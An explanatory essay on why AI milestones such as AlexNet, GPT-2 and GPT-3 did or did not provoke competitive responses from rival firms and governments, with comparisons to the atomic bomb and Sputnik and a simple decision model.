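# AI milestones that failed to provoke rival governments or firms

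## What a demonstration tells rivals and what it makes them do

An AI milestone is a publicly known result showing that a capability or method works, when many informed people had doubted it or had not expected it so soon. Some milestones have made rival companies and governments rush to catch up. Others have taught specialists a great deal but drawn very little visible competition for a year or more. GPT-3 is the most puzzling example of this second kind.

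In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), 117 times as many as GPT-2 a year earlier. The design was old and simple, and mostly the size had changed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern took the result as strong evidence that neural networks keep gaining abilities as model size, data and computing power grow, without new basic ideas. Gwern put the training cost at roughly $5 million, a small sum for a defence ministry. Yet no national government announced a programme to match GPT-3 that year. Gwern, who was mainly watching researchers and laboratories, saw "remarkably little interest" there too, and thought the result was unlikely to start an arms race.

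A milestone's failure to provoke rivals is odd only if proof that something can be done is enough to make others do it. A milestone can affect rivals in two ways, and either effect can be large while the other is small. Its informational effect is the change in rivals' beliefs about what can be built, how, and at what cost. Its motivational effect is the change in how urgently they want to build it themselves. A milestone provokes a rival when it leads that rival to commit money, people or authority to matching or overtaking the result. A non-event is a milestone with a large informational effect and little visible competitive response. The label applies only to a given actor and period, since a result that prompts no response from a finance ministry for two years may be an emergency for a nearby laboratory.

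No one seems to have drawn a clear distinction between what a demonstration tells rivals and what it makes them do, though several papers come close. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) models a research race in which no firm knows how hard the problem is. When a competitor completes an intermediate stage, the firm left behind is less likely to win because the gap has widened. But it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, so it may speed up where simpler models of races have it give up. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) separates the danger of showing that something is possible from the danger of drawing attention to a potent idea that is already in the open literature. Attention is not quite the same as urgency, since a government can notice a result and be unconcerned, but it is unlikely to feel urgency about a result it hasn't noticed.

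### Wiener's secret

The classic argument for the power of the informational effect comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener compared science to codebreaking. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish, because then work on it can pay off. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works differently and, Wiener reckoned, is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. The one secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was therefore that a bomb could be built at all, and it revealed that to everyone. Wiener thought capable scientists and laboratories were spread widely enough that others could repeat the work within a few years anywhere in the world.

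Wiener had some experience to support this claim. During the war, three unrelated military projects ran into the same integral equation. Secrecy kept each from learning of the others' work, so each had to solve it independently. The duplication delayed them by six months to a year, probably more, but did not stop any of them. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, though, and the history of the bomb is a poor test of it. The Soviet Union exploded its first device in 1949, before Wiener's book came out, so "a few years" was not really a forecast. Soviet scientists also knew much more than that a bomb was possible. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) attributes the early date partly to secrets stolen from Los Alamos.

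Wiener wrote that "the extreme consciousness of emergency" and the affront of the Nazi threat had brought Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and others together on one project. He doubted that propaganda alone could hold such a group together through a long peacetime rearmament.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) lists major political commitment as a prerequisite for a bomb, alongside the basic concepts and the development work. Having one of these does not bring the others. The concepts spread almost instantly. After news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Commitment was much slower. The American effort spent years under a badly run committee, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the committee's scientists. It stayed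 filed away until Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it committed itself and $1.8 billion in the three years after, though some of that increase would have come anyway because factories cost more than theory. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but only about 20 scientists on it in 1943, and Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima.

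### Sputnik

The opposite case is the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which went into orbit on 4 October 1957. American officials learned very little from it. The White House had announced a satellite plan in July 1955, and the Soviet Union had announced a similar one soon afterwards. According to Ryan and Keeley, American intelligence analysts estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it by the end of that year. A senior CIA official had judged in 1954 that the two countries were about equally capable of launching one.

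Officials had heard the argument that launching the first satellite mattered for national prestige. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to President Eisenhower, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower was not persuaded, and his administration picked the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which was scientifically attractive but looked likely to take about a year longer than the Army's alternative. Five days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower told reporters that it had not raised his apprehensions "one iota".

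The public reacted differently. Many Americans took the satellite as confirmation that the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile, and NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* says the president's greatest error in the affair was failing to appreciate this psychological side. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), finished within two weeks of the launch, found that allied governments were worried about the military balance and that American prestige was badly damaged. Technical knowledge had not been enough to excite politicians on either side. The NASA historian Erik Conway told Scientific American in *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) that engineers in both countries had to drag their leaders' attention to space.

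After Sputnik's launch, US federal funding for science, space and education rose. The National Science Foundation's budget grew from $49.5 million in fiscal 1958 to $132.9 million in fiscal 1959, according to its funding record. NASA, which Congress created in 1958, received $331 million in fiscal 1959, $964 million in 1961 and $5.25 billion in 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which put more than a billion dollars into education, according to the public broadcaster WVIA (2007).

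Sputnik was only partly responsible for these changes. The evidence is good for the 1959 science budget, because NSF itself describes the larger appropriation as Congress's response to the satellite. But NSF funding had already more than doubled between fiscal 1956 and 1957, from $16.0 million to $38.6 million, so Sputnik accelerated growth that was already under way. Most of NASA's growth came after 1961, when Yuri Gagarin's flight and President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing had given Congress new reasons to spend. The education act passed partly because of how it was presented. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk suggested after the launch that calling an education bill a defence measure would improve its chances, and its sponsors renamed it accordingly. Sputnik helped people get what they already wanted, which is still a motivational effect and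 perhaps a typical one.

The term "Sputnik moment" comes from this episode and means an event that shocks a country or firm into a large effort to catch up. Commentators used it again when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

### A simple model

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a rival acts if

p × V > C

where p is the rival's belief that its effort will succeed, V is what it would gain (or avoid losing) by succeeding, and C is the cost of trying, including the engineers it must pull off other work. Set C at 10. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

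| | V = 10 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 2, no action | 4, no action |
| p = 0.6 | 6, no action | 12, action |

A demonstration that raises p from 0.2 to 0.6 prompts the rival with V = 20 to act, as its expected gain rises from 4 to 12. The rival with V = 10 hears the same news and believes it equally, but does not act, as its expected gain rises only from 2 to 6. Because p and V are multiplied, the effect of changing one depends on the level of the other.

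The rival acts only if p exceeds C/V. With C = 10 and V = 20, the threshold is 0.5, which a convincing result can clear. If V is only 10, the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so proof of feasibility is not enough without a bigger prize or a lower cost. A milestone can also lower the cost by revealing a cheap method. At p = 0.6 and V = 10, acting becomes worthwhile once C drops below 6.

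The model can also explain Sputnik, as a rise in the stakes. American rocket engineers were already confident, so we can set p at 0.9 both before and after the launch. If the stakes rise from 10 to 20, the expected gain goes from 9 to 18 and crosses the threshold for action.

The motivational effect can also be negative. The follower in Choi's model is less likely to win once the leader has moved ahead, so V falls if most of the prize depends on winning. If the same news raises p to 0.6 but cuts V from 20 to 14, pV is 8.4 and the rival does not act.

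Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, formally analyses a related case in which a laboratory publishes verified evidence that its model is dangerous. Its competitor learns that the hazard is real, which makes rushing less attractive, and infers that the laboratory has probably made progress, which makes catching up more valuable while the market is still open. In Ding's numerical example, moving early is worth 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Rushing reduces the return by 3, and by another 3 once the hazard is confirmed. After confirmation, the competitor therefore speeds up only if it believes the laboratory is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Before any news, its expected return from rushing is −1.4. A dangerous finding picked at random for publication would raise the likelihood to 70 per cent and the return to +1. If the lead were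 too large to close, however, news of progress would discourage the competitor. Ding's model concerns beliefs about how far ahead the leader is, whereas p concerns whether one's own attempt will work, and real announcements usually shift both.

The simple version treats each rival as a single decision-maker, although Eisenhower and Congress plainly disagreed about how much Sputnik mattered. It also leaves out timing. A rival that thinks a response is worthwhile may still wait a year if it expects the cost to fall.

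### What counts as a response

It is easy to claim after the fact that a milestone "started a race", so a response counts here only if it has a known date, required substantial resources and can be traced to the milestone.

The date matters because plans often predate the event that seems to have inspired them. The administration chose Vanguard in 1955, before Sputnik, although the project looks like a response to it. Ding asks for the same check on reactions to safety warnings, which means comparing the rival's action with its existing schedules for deployment and for compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), and separating a push for capability from a purely defensive step. The cost criterion rules out speeches, worried reports and strategy documents with no budget. Traceability means that participants, or records from the time, connect the action to the milestone. OpenAI's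 own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics is unusually clear about this connection. According to Ding, the company reported starting a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That establishes the date and the link, but not how many people and how much compute OpenAI put into the effort.

Governments were almost the only actors in the nuclear and space precedents, which is not true of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It reports the common objections that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private actors do much of the research. Both differences affect who might respond to a demonstration, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of actor.

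Rival laboratories read the papers closely, so their beliefs tend to shift first, but they often lack the compute to respond. Large firms can afford the compute, but what they stand to gain depends on whether the result threatens a business they already have. The home government has less catching up to do because a domestic company holds the lead. Foreign governments may see a military or prestige stake, as the US government did after the Sputnik launch in 1957, but they are slow even when alarmed. The enlarged NSF appropriation took effect on 1 July 1958, almost nine months after the launch. Two years of government inaction is therefore better evidence of indifference than one month, which shows very little.

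Actors' responses also need to be classified. Funding a laboratory to build a comparable model counts as competing. Blocking a rival's access to advanced chips counts as restricting, and should be recorded separately because it can preserve a lead without building anything. Regulating one's own firms is neither competing nor restricting, and does not count as being provoked, even if the milestone strongly prompted it. A government might do all three in the same month for different reasons.

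The standard misses a secret programme until somebody publishes its dates and budget. It can also miss corporate responses, because companies rarely announce that they have moved a team onto copying a competitor. A finding that a milestone provoked no response therefore covers only visible behaviour, and later disclosures can overturn it.

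## AlexNet and GPT-2: what they showed and who reacted

AlexNet (2012) and GPT-2 (2019) were both neural networks that small teams built mostly from known ideas, and both gave rivals reason to think that larger versions would do better. Large firms competed hard for the people behind AlexNet. Others copied GPT-2 within months, but many of them were students and academics using free computing time. In Washington, discussion of GPT-2 centered on fake news.

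### AlexNet's result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Every year from 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran a contest in which computer programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and then ran them on new ones. Each program made five guesses per picture, and the organisers counted it as right if any guess matched the label. In 2010 the best program was right about 72 per cent of the time, according to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), which OpenAI's policy director submitted to the House Science Committee.

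In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winning score, so conventional methods had more or less stopped improving.

The Toronto program, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network with eight layers and about 60 million parameters. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complicated shapes. During training, backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to a wrong answer, and the program adjusts each one slightly. Hinton had co-written a landmark paper on backpropagation in 1986, but according to Inside Angle, a 3M blog, most AI researchers did not pursue it for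 decades.

The team trained AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video-game players and cost roughly $500 each. Training a neural network consists mostly of simple calculations, and graphics cards can do many of them at once.

The team's method mattered as much as its margin. Most other entrants fed hand-designed features, such as counts of edges at different angles, to a statistical classifier. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels. Part of its design suits images, since it tests every position in a picture for the same small pattern. But backpropagation works the same way on sound or text, and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM had already used deep networks (those with many layers) to cut errors in speech recognition. Success on both problems made it less likely that either result was a fluke.

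A rival could also learn from the AlexNet paper what to do next. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that removing any one of the middle layers made the network about two percentage points less accurate, which suggested that depth mattered. They also expected faster graphics cards and bigger datasets to improve the results without any new idea. AlexNet therefore gave a rival reason to raise its estimate of its own chances and lower its estimate of the cost.

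In 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland beat human accuracy at recognising traffic signs, using a network similar to AlexNet on graphics cards, but no bidding war followed. ImageNet was much larger and more varied, so AlexNet's win, though still a single result, was harder to dismiss as a special case.

### The bidding for Hinton's company

Firms responded within about two months of the results, which the organisers announced in October 2012. That December, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, Hinton auctioned DNNresearch, a company that he, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up a few months earlier. According to Inside Angle, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu (a Chinese search company) and DeepMind (then an independent start-up in London). Hinton accepted $44 million from Google.

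DNNresearch consisted of its three founders and had no products or services, as Levine noted in *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops*. Google had recently given Hinton's research group a $600,000 grant, and it now paid about 73 times that amount to bring in Hinton and two of his students. The University of Toronto made the sale public in March 2013 with *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), but Levine found no financial details. An observer at the time could date Google's response and trace it to AlexNet, but could not tell how much the company had paid.

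Google also offered Hinton the chance to run larger models than a university could support. Peter Norvig, then a research director at the company, told MIT Technology Review that it had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Google seems to have recognized quite early that larger models worked better, at least for images and speech.

Other firms followed. Baidu, which had lost the auction, announced an Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013. According to Braun (2014), a blog post written just after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook announced in December 2013 that Yann LeCun, another veteran of neural networks, would head its research centre. Amazon set up a research laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Google paid £400 million for DeepMind, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound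 like a sport*. Andrew Ng, a prominent Stanford researcher who had worked at Google, later led research at Baidu.

AlexNet's influence is clearest in the auction, where companies were bidding for the researchers who built it. The Conversation also attributes the wider competition for researchers to the 2012 result. But Google had started its own deep learning project in 2011, and in June 2012, months before the contest, it publicised a network that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to pick out cats from video stills. AlexNet made an existing interest more urgent and showed how much two graphics cards could do. Its link to DeepMind is looser, because DeepMind had its own attractions, including a program that learned to play Atari games, and Braun stressed its "very strong talent pool".

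Firms competed for researchers because few people in 2012 had much experience of making networks like AlexNet train well, and a firm that hired them also kept them from its competitors. No firm needed to buy a company to learn how AlexNet worked, because the Toronto team had published its method and Krizhevsky had released code. Academic groups had less money but could copy the method, and most of the leading entries in the 2013 contest used deep networks.

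### Governments from 2012 to 2016

The American, Chinese and British governments are not known to have cited AlexNet as the reason for any programme in these years. All three were funding related subjects, so their plans are easy to mistake for a reaction.

In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had opened a programme called Deep Learning in 2009, three years before AlexNet, so it was not a response. David Doermann joined DARPA in late 2013 and started its media forensics programme, but that was meant to detect manipulated images and video. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), the White House noted that the best error rate in an image recognition contest had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, and put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. Officials therefore knew about the progress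 that AlexNet had begun, but they cited it as background four years after it, and the accompanying research plan had no budget of its own.

China's government was no quicker to react. In March 2015 Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, which had bid for Hinton, publicly proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project. That July the State Council named AI as one of eleven areas in its "Internet Plus" policy for spreading digital technology through the economy. China's dedicated national AI plan came only in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat leading players at the board game Go.

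Britain put big data and robotics on a list of "eight great technologies" in January 2013 and promised £42 million in 2014 for the Alan Turing Institute, a new centre for data science. Neither step was an attempt to match AlexNet. The government also let Google buy DeepMind, the country's most promising deep learning company.

AlexNet was therefore a non-event for these three governments between 2012 and 2016, but plainly not for the large internet companies. The label fits the later years better than the earlier ones because it requires a large informational effect, and there is little sign that ministers or senior officials had heard of AlexNet in 2013.

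### GPT-2's result

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, on 14 February 2019. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that word a little more likely. To write, the model picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

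To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot else. Web pages include questions followed by answers, and articles followed by summaries, so a model can learn something about answering and summarising without being trained specifically to do either. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages, chosen because users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to them and other users had approved. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was a direct scaled-up version of the company's previous model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

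GPT-2 could continue a made-up news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes for several coherent paragraphs, inventing a biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. But it usually needed a few attempts to produce something good, and it also wrote about fires burning under water. It scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, compared with a previous record of 63.7 and human scores above 92. On a reading comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four existing systems without using the 127,000 training examples they had learned from (Radford, Wu et al., 2019). It was far behind specialised programs at translation and summarisation.

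Radford and colleagues' most useful finding for a rival was that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion" as the model grew, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor adds roughly a fixed amount to the score. If going from 150 million to 1.5 billion parameters adds ten points on some test, the next ten points would take 15 billion parameters, and the ten after that 150 billion. A rival could conclude that progress was dependable, because it required no new idea, or that it was expensive and uncertain, because each step cost about ten times as much as the one before and nobody in 2019 could be sure the trend would continue. OpenAI said it expected performance to increase further with more compute and data.

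Many specialists were unimpressed by GPT-2. Toby Shevlane, a doctoral student at Oxford, interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021 and collected public reactions. One researcher quoted in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the record on a standard test by 0.8. The test measures perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts real text, and GPT-2 had lowered the best score from 18.3 to 17.5. Another researcher wrote that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream research. The critics had a point, since the techniques were familiar. But the size of the advance depended on the test. On one that involves guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6.

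### Who copied it, and why

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It then released larger versions in stages. Shevlane traced what others did in the meantime.

| 2019 | Released by OpenAI | Done by others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
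| May | 345 million | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI announce Grover, a similar model for writing fake news; they publish the training code but hold back the largest versions |
| June | | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announces a copy and then decides not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Two Brown University students release a copy with 1.5 billion parameters; Nvidia publishes code for a model with 8.3 billion but not the model |
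| September | | Salesforce releases a model with 1.6 billion; the Grover team releases its largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

It took just over six months for a model close to the full GPT-2 to become freely available. The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $500,000 worth of free computing time, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted on ten training runs, the first of which turned out best. He thought someone patient could do it for under $10,000. Leahy spent about 200 hours and used roughly $43,000 worth of compute. His copy was much weaker than the original, though the lead researcher on Grover thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data.

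None of these people was trying to overtake OpenAI. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own versions after failing to get adequate access. Leahy said that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "a myth" and that doing something scary was "much cooler". By withholding the model, OpenAI therefore gave some people a motive to copy it that its abilities alone might not have. OpenAI's decision also changed how they behaved afterwards. Leahy kept his copy private after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, persuaded him that careful release was a habit worth establishing before more powerful systems arrived.

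GPT-2 gave Google and Nvidia something to compete over as chip suppliers, and neither needed to care much who had the best language model. Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team all trained their models on Google's cloud service, and Google gave the students their computing time free. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted papers showing large language models running on its own chips, because anyone who built on that work would then have to pay to use them. But Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because it had already received more attention than it wanted over Leahy. Nvidia published code that made such models easy to train on its own chips.

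Larger firms could easily have afforded to build a model like GPT-2, and several did. Hugging Face, then a small company making conversational AI, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs both trained similar models and followed OpenAI's release schedule. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained one with 1.4 billion parameters and did not publish it. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, which it also did not release. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia had held back its model to avoid bad publicity, and that Microsoft had done so because it worried about the risks of generated text. OpenAI's warning seems to have discouraged firms from releasing models more than from building them, which made the competition look smaller than it was.

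Rival laboratories did react to GPT-2, and several matched it within a year. Shevlane puts the computing cost of matching it at $25,000 to $50,000, which is trivial for Google or Microsoft. Nvidia's model was between five and six times the size of GPT-2, and Microsoft's was about eleven times. Large firms knew that models of GPT-2's size worked, so doubts about feasibility cannot explain why they did not put more into them. Such doubts could still explain why nobody else went straight to a model a hundred times larger, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

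### A disinformation problem

OpenAI did much to shape how Washington understood GPT-2. In 2018 its staff had described the model as "deep fakes for text", after the faked videos then in the news. A senior member recalled colleagues asking that it not be released before the November 2018 midterm elections. Staff also expected Google to publish something similar without any warning, and wanted to shape the discussion first. The announcement listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI asked governments to monitor the spread and progress of AI more systematically, but did not ask them to build anything.

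President Trump signed the executive order creating the American AI Initiative on 11 February, three days before the GPT-2 announcement, so the order was not a response. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research but provided no new money.

The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfake videos on 13 June 2019. Beavers (2019), in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*, described it as one of the first congressional hearings specifically on the subject. The concern was the 2020 presidential election. According to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Intelligence Committee, 2019), chairman Adam Schiff played clips of a cloned voice and swapped faces, and said a troll farm might use text-generating algorithms to flood social media with false stories.

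Jack Clark, appearing for OpenAI, named GPT-2 in his written evidence, under the heading "OpenAI's experience with fake media", but not in his opening statement. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) explained that OpenAI had built the model as part of its research towards artificial general intelligence, by training a simple system on a large amount of text and studying what abilities emerged. It added in a footnote that larger models tend to be better at a variety of tasks. A reader could have found the case for scaling there, but Clark asked the government to measure progress in synthetic media, fund research into detecting fakes and educate the public, and asked platforms to label where content came from.

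The other witnesses also focused on faked media. Doermann, who had by then left DARPA, told members that "this is a race", meaning one between people who fake media and people who detect it. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute came closest to describing a foreign competitor when he said that China's AI capabilities rivalled America's and that China might outpace Russia in synthetic media. He recommended gathering intelligence on adversaries who could use deepfakes, planning responses to smear campaigns, and labelling synthetic content. None of the four witnesses suggested in their opening statements that the United States should build a better language model, but the hearing was about forgery, so they had no particular reason to.

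Thirteen days later Clark gave the House Science Committee a much broader account of AI progress. He said the compute behind leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, compared with about 12-fold if it had followed the usual improvement in computer chips, and warned that AI might advance faster than people intuitively expected. This general argument was why GPT-2 mattered, but the hearing was about ethics and social effects, and his examples of progress were image recognition, speech recognition and game playing. He asked for more public research funding and for something like a weather forecasting service for AI.

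Congress did act on deepfakes in the defence authorisation act of December 2019, which required a report on foreign governments' use of them and allowed up to $5 million in prizes for better ways to detect them. Gwern thought training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about the same amount.

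## GPT-3: an early result and a quiet first year

GPT-2 had shown that a bigger language model did better on most tests. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a handful of examples, mainly because OpenAI had made the model more than 100 times larger. The result came sooner than most specialists expected, and by July 2020 it was exciting people well outside the field. Yet no rival announced a comparable model that year, and GPT-3 had hardly any visible effect on American and British plans for AI.

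### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on a large amount of general text, then "fine-tuned" it by adjusting its parameters on thousands of examples of one task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped the fine-tuning. They put the task into the prompt (the text the model continues), usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, without changing the model's parameters. To get a French translation, for instance, a user could list some English sentences with their French versions and end with a new English sentence. The researchers called this few-shot learning. In the zero-shot version, the prompt contained only an instruction.

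The method worked very well on some tests. One of them, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage. Language models lose accuracy on it because nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must end the sentence, so they also assign probability to words that could continue it. With a few fill-in-the-blank examples to show the format, GPT-3 got 86.4 per cent right, compared with a previous record of 68.0. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, it scored 71.2 per cent, compared with 60.5 for the best fine-tuned model that answered without looking anything up and 68.0 for a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

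GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and write news articles that people struggled to tell from human ones. But it was weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a story, it scored 79.3 per cent, compared with a record of 85.6 and a human score of 95.6. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. Brown and colleagues checked the effect on the results and judged it small on most tests.

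### Why it supported the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI trained eight models of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Differences between the models were therefore mostly due to size.

The models' errors fell along a smooth curve. Gwern gives the formula as

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token and C is the training compute, in units of a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much compute would bring it down to about 1.55, and a hundred times to about 1.39. Earlier work at OpenAI had found this kind of curve in smaller models, and GPT-3 extended it by a factor of 100 in compute with hardly any departure.

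Each tenfold increase in compute cut the models' loss by only a tenth, but their ability to use examples changed much more. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent and raised GPT-3's by 10 per cent. OpenAI had trained all eight models only to predict text, with no special mechanism for learning from a prompt, yet the larger ones were better at using examples.

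GPT-3 also contradicted a recent argument against scaling. Other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of the largest models improved the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 per cent, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the old LAMBADA record by 8 points, even without examples in its prompt. Gwern, who was much more sympathetic to scaling, had also suspected that the gains from scaling were starting to slow and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

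The curve could still have flattened at a trillion parameters, and it predicts loss, not abilities. In December 2020 Gwern observed that almost no researcher would go on record about what a trillion-parameter model would be able to do. A rival could accept all the paper's results and still doubt that a larger model was worth paying for.

### How early was it?

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, later estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates.

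| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the average notable AI system would use as much compute as GPT-3 | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| When the trend for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's remark that GPT-3 pushed other laboratories forward by about a year | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted sum is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 10.9 months.

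The estimate based on average systems is probably too late, as Cottier acknowledged, because experts were watching the most expensive models rather than typical ones. The estimate based on a tenth of GPT-3's compute is meant to correct for this. Individual language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend implied, so an informed observer should have been ready for one that did. But Cottier judged that spread by eye from a chart and took the error range from the other compute estimate. The researcher's remark was offhand and was more about GPT-3's effect on other laboratories than about anyone's expectations.

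The interval looks too narrow. It excludes two of the three estimates that went into it, 2 months and 25 months, and Cottier said it should probably be wider because the two compute estimates share the same data. Dropping the compute estimate based on average systems lowers the result to about 5 months. GPT-3 was therefore probably early, but it could have been early by anywhere from a few months to well over a year.

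Both compute estimates also reflect how surprising OpenAI's spending was, and someone could have predicted the spending without predicting few-shot learning. Cottier thought the most likely reason GPT-3 came early was that OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than others, especially Google.

### A quiet paper and a noisy July

OpenAI deliberately kept the release quiet. Its staff told Shevlane that they wrote the paper to avoid hype and included plenty about the model's weaknesses. They also held it back for some months because they worried about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One of them conceded that a delay of months "doesn't really count" and said it was a strain to wait when another laboratory might publish first. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI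 deliberately delayed publication by about four months.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but withheld the model, reasoning that the model would be the hard part for a bad actor to recreate. Some safety-minded researchers told Shevlane they thought the paper was the more dangerous of the two to release, because it showed everyone what scale could do.

Few people seemed to notice GPT-3 at first. Gwern noted that there was no blog post, no media campaign and little public discussion "beyond the snidely dismissive". This may be partly because the paper consisted largely of benchmark tables. Gwern thought nothing in the raw scores would lead a reader to expect the jokes, poems and working code that GPT-3 could produce.

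That summer OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to the model, and in July they began posting examples of what it could do, including writing code for web pages. Cottier dates the great rise in attention to these posts, not to the paper. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) even gives July 2020 as the month OpenAI unveiled GPT-3. Zimmermann's introduction to *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of essays by philosophers, said the model was "galvanizing public debate and controversy". Some technologists hoped or feared that it was a step towards AGI. Others, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought this was greatly overstated.

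The model did not change between May and July, so specialists who had read the paper learned relatively little new about what was feasible. For everyone else, the examples were the first evidence they could judge for themselves. Researchers' official response also became more favourable, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* received an outstanding paper award and a fifteen-minute talk at the NeurIPS conference on 7 December 2020.

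### Two contemporary tests

In late July 2020 the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms, "with timelines measured in months". He argued that GPT-3 was the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value", and that companies could afford to spend vastly more on a single model than any of them had so far.

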